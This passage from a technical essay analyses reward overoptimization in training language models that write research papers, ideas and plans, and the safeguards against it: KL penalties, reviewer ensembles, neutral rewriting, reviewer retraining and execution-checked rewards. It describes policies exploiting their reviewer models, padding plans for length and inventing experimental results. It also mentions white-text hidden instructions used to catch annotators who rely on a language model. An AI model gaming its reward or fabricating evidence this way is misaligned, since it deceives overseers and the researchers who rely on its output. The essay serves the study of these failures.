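These numbers still don't establish that quality fell, because no expert rated unselected drafts or papers from before preference training. The experts gave the selected papers 4.8, so selection helped a little if they would have given unselected drafts 4.5, and did harm if they would have given them 5.1.

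The samples are small as well. If papers' scores have a standard deviation of one point, the average of ten papers has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.6. The published results include no measure of spread, and it is unclear whether the three experts read the same papers. The experts may also have used the middle of the scale differently from CycleReviewer or ICLR's reviewers. Including some human-written papers in each expert's set would have helped check this.

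### Research plans graded with hidden rubrics

Goel and colleagues avoided invented results by training a model to write plans only. Their policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, receives a research goal and describes how to pursue it. They used Llama 4 Maverick to extract goals from published papers, each with a rubric listing the requirements a good plan should meet. Claude 4 Sonnet cut each rubric from 15 items to 10 and kept the best goal from each paper. The machine-learning set had 6,872 goals for training and 685 for testing.

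One goal was to design an automatic system that improves the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools. Some of its rubric items repeated requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation, and others covered unstated ones, such as a rule for when to stop revising the documentation.

A frozen copy of the starting model graded the plans. It had access to the rubric and a reference solution, both hidden from the policy. A rubric item counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines on matters such as specificity, justification and cost. The grader had to list the plan's weaknesses before scoring it, because models of this size were otherwise too lenient.

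Like RebuttalAgent's judge, this grader is a copy of the policy. It was not fitted to peer reviews, so it is not a reviewer model. The hidden rubric gives it an advantage, because checking a plan against a list of requirements is easier than thinking of those requirements.

In early experiments the plans became much longer during training. A longer plan is likely to cover more rubric items, and language-model judges tend to favour length anyway. Goel and colleagues therefore limited the final plan to 750 words and changed the reward to:

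$$R = \frac{\text{rubric items satisfied}}{\text{rubric items}} - \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the plan is too long or wrongly formatted}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A plan that satisfied 7 of 10 items earned 0.7, or −0.3 if it exceeded the 750-word limit. The limit applied only to the plan, so the model could reason at greater length before writing it. The limit stopped the model from gaining reward through length, but the model could still fit more detail into 750 words.

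### When the stronger judge stopped agreeing

Goel and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO, using eight plans per goal and no KL penalty. During training, they had Claude 4 Sonnet grade plans for a separate set of goals. Scores from the policy's own grader rose throughout, but from about step 120 Claude's scores no longer rose as fast. They interpreted this as overoptimization and used the version from step 100 for the main results.

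On the guideline for specificity, both judges' scores rose at first, but after about step 140 only the training grader's kept rising. On the guideline for cost and effort, the training grader's scores rose while Claude's fell. The researchers found more unnecessary detail in plans from late in training, which may have led the training grader, the weaker of the two judges, to score them too highly.

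This is clearer evidence of overoptimization than the CycleResearcher results, because it follows one policy over time. However, it doesn't show that overall quality fell. Goel and colleagues describe the two overall scores as diverging, but the only decline they report in the main run is on cost and effort.

The best stopping point, judged by Claude's scores, also varied, so a developer could not have copied a safe number of steps from one model to another. It was step 100 for the machine-learning and arXiv versions of the 30B model and step 140 for the medical version. Among smaller models trained on the machine-learning goals, it was step 100 for Gemma 3 and step 200 for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

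A KL penalty reduced the gains from training. For a Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters, Claude counted 12.0 percent of rubric items as satisfied before training. After training against the 30B grader, the figure was 29.7 percent without the penalty and 23.3 percent with it. Slower learning under the penalty may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the plans' specificity scores eventually got worse with the penalty and did not without it.

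Imitating the reference solutions through supervised fine-tuning made the same small model much worse. It then satisfied only 3.4 percent of items, even though it had become better at predicting the text of reference solutions it had not seen. It copied their style, down to the first word, and began to miss requirements stated in the goal. In CycleResearcher, imitating published papers produced most of the final score, but that score came from CycleReviewer, and the experts did not review any papers from the imitation stage.

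### What 25 experts preferred

The human study compared plans from the trained 30B model and its starting version for 100 machine-learning goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, which were labeled only A and B. The 25 experts ranged from graduate students to senior practitioners. At 45 minutes per judgment, the judging took 225 hours in total.

Goel and colleagues also had to make sure that the judgments came from humans. During a pilot, they caught an annotator using a language model, so they hid instructions in the guidelines in white text. A language model given the document would read them and insert a telltale phrase into its answer.

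The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0 percent of judgments, with a margin of 5.3 percentage points. They gave its plans an average of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the starting model. On the separate criteria, the trained model's plan won as follows:

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
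| Sound experiments | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is the strongest evidence from human experts for any of the systems discussed so far. The study was much larger than CycleResearcher's, compared the same model before and after training, and held each model to the same word limit. The experts also gave low marks for feasibility, which confirms a fault that Claude had found and the training grader had missed.

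The experts preferred the trained model's plans on average, but this is weak evidence about any individual plan. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the starting model's plan for 2. If each expert had independently picked the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time, all three would have picked it for about 34 goals and the starting model's plan for about 3. The experts therefore agreed about particular plans no more than their general preference would predict, although ties may explain some of the disagreement.

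The study also covers only one version of the trained policy, from step 100. Experts did not rate later versions, so it is unknown whether they would have seen the same divergence as Claude, or seen it earlier or later.

### Choosing a stronger judge

Goel and colleagues checked how well three language models predicted the experts' choices. Raw agreement can be high by chance when most votes go the same way, so they also reported Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

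| Judge | Agreement with the expert majority | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 |

Claude, the judge used to decide when to stop training, was the worst of the three at predicting which plan the experts would prefer. During training, however, it checked rubric items instead of choosing between plans. It was far stricter than the experts on those items. When most experts considered an item in a trained model's plan unsatisfied, Claude's verdict matched theirs 96 percent of the time, but when most considered it satisfied, Claude's verdict matched only 34 percent of the time. A strict judge can still track changes during training, so the stopping point may have been reasonable, but the study does not show that it was the best one.

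Claude's ranking of the models also depended on how it evaluated their plans. For medical goals, it counted 38.8 percent of rubric items as satisfied in the starting model's plans and 43.5 percent in the plans of the model trained on medicine. In direct comparisons, however, it chose the trained model's plan only 28.5 percent of the time. The ranking reversed in the same way for the arXiv goals. GPT-5 and Gemini preferred the trained models in both fields, and there were no expert ratings to resolve the disagreement.

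Regrading with a stronger model and the same training rubric can reveal where the weaker grader misapplied the rubric, but not whether the rubric itself omits something important. Finding such omissions requires asking the judge a different question, such as which plan a researcher would rather follow.

### What each kind of judge can detect

The tests differ in which failures they could have exposed:

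| Judge outside training | Likely to detect | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second model trained on similar data | Tricks that work on one reviewer only | Preferences that both models learned from the same reviews |
| Stronger model using the same criteria | Mistakes by the weaker grader, and when they begin to matter | Faults in the criteria, and its own biases |
| Experts who don't know which system wrote the text | Vagueness, needless complexity and plans of little use to a researcher | Plausible invented results, and methods that fail only in practice |

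Expert evaluations are most useful when the experts supplied none of the reward. Gu and colleagues trained a separate policy on each PhD researcher's ratings, then asked that researcher to compare the policy's ideas with GPT-4.1's. One researcher preferred the policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. Random choices would produce a combined total at least that high about 8 percent of the time. The ideas were new to the researchers, so the test measures whether the trained policies matched their taste, but not whether other experts would value the ideas. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because GPT-4.1 was not the policies' starting model.

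None of these studies carried out the proposals to see whether the highly rated ones worked better, including the one in which Salimi and colleagues had experts rate anonymised ideas. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and regard expert preference as a useful substitute when the model's job is to assist researchers. Expert preference is a reasonable standard for a plan that a person will revise before using, but a weaker one for a finished paper that reports results.

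Nobody has yet had experts evaluate the same research agent at successive points in training. Using the method of Goel and colleagues at five points would take about 1,125 hours. A design that would need less expert time is to have several language models score every saved version, then send experts only the starting version, the version those models rate highest, and a much later one. For CycleResearcher, experts should also review unselected drafts, best-of-100 drafts and human preprints on the same topics, to separate the effects of training, selection and the experts' own strictness.

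## Safeguards built into training

Outside judges can reveal that a policy is exploiting its reviewer, but they don't prevent it. Developers can also change the training itself. They can limit how far the policy moves, combine several reviewers, remove persuasive wording before scoring, retrain the reviewer on the policy's papers, or tie the reward to real experiments. Much of the evidence for these safeguards comes from general language models rather than research writers:

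| Safeguard | Use in training research-writing models | Where researchers measured its effect |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | RebuttalAgent, Scientific Thinker and the TCS idea generator | Chat models, and a small model that writes research plans |
| Several separately trained reviewers | None of the systems described so far | Chat and summarisation models |
| Neutral rewriting and a separate quality judge | TIGER | TIGER's own ideas, with a language model as judge |
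| Retraining the reviewer | Proposed for CycleResearcher | Small general-purpose models |
| Running the proposed experiments | None of the systems described so far | An agent whose weights never change |

### KL penalties and their settings

With a KL penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

Here r is the reviewer's score for output y, π_ref is a frozen starting model, and the coefficient λ is the price of each nat of movement. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

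$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

This formula shows why a small λ is risky. If the reviewer overrates a draft by one point, that draft becomes e^(1/λ) times more probable relative to an equally good draft that the reviewer scores correctly. That factor is 7.4 when λ is 0.5, 55 when it is 0.25, and about 22,000 when it is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows more generally that the loss from training on a flawed reward grows exponentially with the size of the reward's errors and with 1/λ.

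In experiments on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO, GRPO and DPO gained much less reward than the theoretical maximum for the same KL divergence, while best-of-n sampling came close to it. A developer who wants to keep a policy near its starting point may therefore do better to sample several drafts and pick the one the reviewer scores highest than to train the policy, provided that higher scores reflect better papers.

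He et al. trained RebuttalAgent with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001. GRPO normally divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so the penalty per nat, in reward points, is the coefficient times that standard deviation. If the scores of replies to one comment have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the penalty is 0.0005 points per nat, or 0.05 points if the policy moves 100 nats. The penalty shrinks further as the replies become more alike, which is when the remaining differences in score are most likely to be error.

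The KL penalty was so small that it probably did little to restrain RebuttalAgent. Using a low learning rate and stopping after 50 steps may have mattered more. The ablations by He and colleagues vary the reward, the training data and the algorithm but not the KL coefficient, so they don't show what the penalty contributed.

A coefficient 100 times larger comes from a system that trains a reviewer, not a writer. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to review papers, then used GRPO to make its ratings track later citations. They set the KL coefficient to 0.1, with the fine-tuned model as the reference. For a rating r and a paper with c citations, the reward is

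$$R = 10 - 1.8\,|r - \hat{c}| + 4\cdot\mathbf{1}[c > 150 \text{ and } r \ge 7], \qquad \hat{c} = \min(10,\ c/5)$$

The last term adds a bonus of 4 for rating a very highly cited paper at least 7. A paper with 30 citations has a target rating of 6, so rating it 6 earns 10 and rating it 8 earns 6.4.

Rasool and colleagues describe the penalty as a guard against over-optimization, but their model has less to exploit than a paper-writing policy does. Citation counts are fixed records that a generated review can't change. The model may learn which topics attract citations, but it can't earn reward by persuading a judge. ReviewGuard's penalty setting of 0.1 is therefore weak evidence for the setting a paper-writing policy would need.

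Other developers left the penalty out. Gu and colleagues set its coefficient to zero for TIGER, and Salimi and colleagues did the same for their idea generator. Goel and colleagues trained a small plan-writing model with and without a penalty, and it improved less with the penalty. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that a penalty affected the gold reward in much the same way as stopping training early.

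A penalty also does not correct the reviewer's errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that developers want a policy to move away from its starting model when doing so actually improves its output. The penalty is the same for a better experimental plan as for more boastful wording if both require the same KL divergence.

CycleResearcher's loss instead has a likelihood term, which makes CycleReviewer's preferred draft more probable but doesn't limit how far the policy can move. On its own, the term is lowest for a policy that always writes the preferred draft word for word. In the earlier worked example, the preferred draft had 18,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.80, so that policy would be 14,400 nats from the policy before the update. CycleResearcher's cautious training settings presumably keep it far from such a policy.

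### Combining several reviewers

An ensemble scores each draft with several reward models. If their errors differ, a draft that fools one of them will get lower scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k:

$$\text{mean: } \bar{R} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i R_i \qquad \text{uncertainty-weighted: } \bar{R} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2$$

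The uncertainty-weighted score subtracts a multiple of the variance, so it falls when the reviewers disagree. In this formula, λ sets the size of that deduction and has nothing to do with KL divergence. An invented example with three reviewers and λ = 0.5 shows how the methods differ:

| Draft | True quality | Reviewers' scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
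| Honest draft | 5.5 | 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Exploits one reviewer | 4.6 | 4.5, 4.7, 8.2 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Exploits all three | 5.0 | 6.4, 6.5, 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.5 |

Taking the mean of the reviewers' scores ranks the draft that exploits one reviewer above the honest draft, an error that the other two methods correct. But all three methods give the highest score to the draft that exploits every reviewer, because the reviewers agree about it.

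Coste and colleagues tested these methods on a chat model with 1.4 billion parameters, using five reward models and a larger gold model. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. Ensembles raised the final gold score of best-of-n sampling over that of a single reward model by up to 75 percent with these noisy labels and up to about 30 percent without the noise. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted methods showed no overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, even with 12,500 answers per prompt. Averaging the reward models' scores did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

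In reinforcement learning, the two cautious ensemble methods alone only reduced overoptimization, but adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. An ensemble may therefore let developers use a much weaker penalty, giving the policy more room for useful changes.

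Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. For each task and model size, the resulting 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Their scores differed much more on text that a policy had optimised, especially when they came from different pretrained models. For two of the tasks, reward models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different outputs from the same set of 16 more than half the time.

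Ensembles of reward models did better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds outperformed single reward models. However, policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. For example, summarisation models wrote summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for overall quality, and chat models overused formulaic answer formats.

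Eisenstein and colleagues also found that a reward model overrates outputs that another reward model selected if both come from the same pretrained model. This is another reason to doubt the second reviewer that Weng and colleagues used to test for reward hacking.

Adding reviewers helps less when they share errors. Suppose each reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, as in the earlier estimate for CycleReviewer, and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging five reviewers lowers the typical error to 0.70 points, compared with 0.40 if the errors were independent, and no number of reviewers can lower it below 0.64. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a similar result for policies. As an ensemble grows, training on it approaches training on the gold reward if the members' errors are unbiased, but the effect of shared errors remains.

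An ensemble of different existing reviewer models might work better for paper writing than several copies of one. CycleReviewer, DeepReviewer and ReviewRL started from Mistral, Phi and Qwen models. But all three were trained on machine-learning conference reviews, so they may have learned the same preferences. In the experiment on rhetoric, five AI reviewers from several companies all tended to favour assertive claims of novelty and emphatic framing of evidence. A policy that learned those habits would write papers like the last draft in the example.

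Developers would also need to put the reviewers on a common scale. If one reviewer always scores a point lower than the others, its score is always the worst case and the others have no effect. Researchers disagree about whether the worst-case score is the best choice. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it performed worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, whereas *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) prefers it because it is simple and handles uncertainty well.

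Size is another obstacle, since five models as large as CycleReviewer would have 615 billion parameters in total. *Scalable Ensembling* reduces the number of parameters by giving one shared language model several small output layers, each producing its own score. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Both approaches need less compute than an ensemble of separate models, but the findings of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that scores from one shared model will share many errors.

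### Why CycleReviewer's panel is not an ensemble

CycleReviewer averages the scores of several simulated reviewers, but the same model weights generate all the reviewers, so averaging can't remove the errors they share.

Using the lowest simulated score instead of the average would probably not help much. Even the lowest simulated scores for CycleResearcher's best-of-100 drafts averaged 6.01, while human experts gave such drafts an average of 4.8.

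Uncertainty-weighted scoring would have a different problem because CycleReviewer learned to reproduce the range of opinions in real sets of reviews. A wide range of simulated scores may mean that reviewers would disagree about the paper, not that the model's own estimate is uncertain. Penalizing that range could discourage unconventional ideas without penalizing conventional but overrated papers.

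The judging panel that Salimi and colleagues built is not an independent ensemble either, because all its members are copies of one model.

### Rewriting ideas before scoring them

TIGER tries to remove the benefit of persuasive wording. Gu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to write short research ideas that suit a particular researcher's taste. The learned reward model predicts that researcher's ratings and isn't fitted to peer reviews, but a policy could exploit it in much the same way as a reviewer model.

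For each research request, the policy writes eight ideas. A frozen Qwen model rewrites each idea in plain language, with instructions to remove hype and unsupported certainty without changing the scientific content. The reward model scores only the rewritten version, and GRPO uses that score to adjust the probability of the original text. Calling an idea "revolutionary" should therefore not increase its reward.

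Another frozen Qwen model judges the original idea for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. It scores each quality from 0 to 4, and a score of s leads to a penalty of (4 − s)/4. The full reward is

$$R = s_{taste} - p_{faithful} - p_{novel} - p_{feasible} - p_{significant} - p_{coherent} - p_{format} - p_{length}$$

The faithfulness penalty applies when an idea misrepresents earlier work, invents a gap in the literature or presents expected results as findings. An idea in the wrong format loses 2 points. The length penalty is zero up to 2,000 characters and rises steadily to 2 points at 4,000.

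Suppose an idea scores 4.6 for taste and 3, 2, 3, 3 and 4 for the five qualities. The quality penalties total 1.25. If the idea is 2,500 characters long, it loses another 0.5, leaving a reward of 2.85.

Gu and colleagues removed the safeguards one at a time from a policy they had trained for GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model that played the part of a researcher. Terra then chose between ideas from the full and reduced versions for 76 new requests:

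| What the reduced version lacked | Full version preferred | Reduced version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 | 7 |
| Learned reward model | 51 | 25 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 | 31 |

Removing the quality judge did far more damage than removing the learned reward model. The reward model was trained on Terra's own ratings, yet Terra usually rejected ideas from the policy that relied on this model without the quality judge. Overoptimization would produce this result, but Gu and colleagues don't report how highly the reward model scored those ideas, so the policy may instead have learned less.

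Another comparison also suggests that the learned reward model was of limited use by itself. Terra preferred the full policy's idea to a single idea from the untrained model in 60 of 76 pairs. It preferred the full policy's idea just as often when the untrained model wrote eight ideas and the reward model chose one.

The evidence for neutral rewriting is weaker. If the rewriting made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 31 would occur about 14 percent of the time. Terra had also supplied the ratings for the reward model, so it was not a fully independent judge. Gu and colleagues did not repeat these ablations with their two human researchers.

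The penalties may also need different weights for different judges. Gu and colleagues used the same penalties for human ratings, which ran from −2 to 2, and for the language models' total scores, which ran from 0 to 7. A full set of quality penalties can therefore exceed the gap between a human researcher's lowest and highest possible ratings.

Neutral rewriting depends on the rewriter preserving the idea. If the rewriter repairs a confused plan, the policy is rewarded for a plan it did not write. Gu and colleagues say that the rewriter's faithfulness and the quality judge's reliability both need further testing. The rewriter, the quality judge and the reward model all started from Qwen3.8-27B, so they may also miss the same faults.

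Both safeguards would be less effective for full papers. A rewriter that preserves scientific content would also preserve CycleResearcher's invented results. A quality judge can object to any claim in a research proposal that its experiment has already succeeded, since nobody has run it, but in a paper the same claim may be true, and the judge can't check it from the text.

RebuttalAgent's reward for avoiding stock templates is a narrower safeguard that affects only the style of a reply. He et al. illustrate it with two replies to a reviewer who asked whether an algorithm must start again when new variables appear. The policy trained without this reward answered yes, while the one trained with it answered no. At least one of those answers is wrong, and the template score can't be used to tell which.

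### Retraining the reviewer

Weng and colleagues propose updating CycleReviewer alongside CycleResearcher so that the policy can't keep exploiting the same flaws in the reviewer. But CycleReviewer stayed fixed in their experiments, as did the judges for RebuttalAgent and TIGER. Salimi and colleagues came closer to this proposal. Between training runs, they identified by hand how their policy was exploiting the judge and rewrote the judge's instructions.

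After each round, a developer would add the new reviews to all the earlier data and refit the reviewer model on the combined set. This approach worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

Human reviewers should see many of the highest-scoring drafts, because these are the most likely to contain tricks that fooled the reviewer model. But if people review only overrated drafts, the reviewer model may learn to mark down everything in the policy's style. That would lower the scores of all the policy's drafts without helping the model choose the better of two, which preference training depends on. The new training data should therefore also include good drafts by the same policy.

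Human reviews would take a lot of expert time. Weng and colleagues' experts each rated 20 papers in a week. At that pace, three reviews for each of 500 papers would take one expert 75 weeks per round. A stronger language model could review the papers at lower cost, but the retrained reviewer would then inherit that model's blind spots.

Neither approach would solve the problem of invented evidence. The experts in the CycleResearcher study also gave its fabricated papers the higher soundness scores, so reviews like theirs could make the problem worse. The labels would have to record whether anyone had run the experiments and what the results were.

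### Rewards from real experiments

A reward based on executed code can check some things that a reviewer model can't. In *AlphaResearch*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) combine the two in an agent that searches for better algorithms. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reviewer model on 24,445 ICLR records from 2017 to 2024 to predict a paper's average rating from its abstract. The agent is OpenAI's o4-mini, and its weights never change, so *AlphaResearch* does not show what happens when a policy trains on this kind of reward.

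At each step, the agent proposes an idea based on an earlier attempt. If the reviewer model scores the idea 5.5 or lower, the system discards it. Otherwise the agent writes a program, and separate code checks that the program's answer satisfies the problem's rules and measures how good the answer is. Only this measurement determines which solution is best, so the reviewer model can reject a good idea or let a bad one through, but it can't make a bad program count as successful.

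The agent beat the best human result on two of eight problems, both of which involved packing circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. With 32 circles, it reached 2.939, compared with the human record of 2.936. The checking program measures the radii directly, so these improvements do not depend on how persuasively the agent described its idea.

The reviewer model's benefit is less clear. On 100 ICLR 2025 papers, it correctly identified whether the rating was above 5.5 in 72 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for human annotators, a difference within sampling error. In a test on a circle-packing problem, it rejected 151 ideas. Of these, 108 led to programs that failed to run and 43 led to programs that worked, which Yu and colleagues count as 71.5 percent accuracy.

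That figure should be compared with the failure rate among ideas that the reviewer model accepted. Yu and colleagues report an execution success rate of 28.9 percent for circle packing. If this is a percentage of the programs that the agent ran, about 71 percent of the accepted ideas failed too, and the filter did no better than discarding ideas at random. If it is a percentage of all proposals, between 52 and 59 percent of the accepted ideas failed, and the filter was modestly useful. In either case, a program that runs can still contain a poor algorithm.

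The reviewer model's preferences can influence the agent even without training, because the agent builds new ideas on earlier ones that passed the filter. Across 1,000 proposals, its ideas scored higher with the reviewer model than those of an agent that used only execution results, even when the comparison included the rejected ideas. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign of better ideas, but the higher scores may partly come from the agent repeating features that the reviewer model rates highly. They acknowledge that review scores don't necessarily match an idea's later usefulness.

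A paper-writing policy could use a similar arrangement. The system would run each proposed experiment and insert the measured results before the reviewer model scored the draft. If the policy wrote three drafts for each of CycleResearcher's 4,152 reference lists, at ten hours per paper as before, the experiments would take about 125,000 hours, or just over five days on 1,000 machines.

Checking a random sample of drafts would require fewer experiments. Suppose the policy writes its own results, invented results raise the average review score by 0.5 points, and the developer runs the experiments for one draft in ten. The penalty for a false result would have to exceed 5 points to outweigh the gain on average. The penalty would also have to allow for ordinary variation between runs, or the policy would lose reward for honest results that failed to repeat exactly.

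Real results would still leave the policy free to choose weak baselines, easy datasets or an unimportant question.
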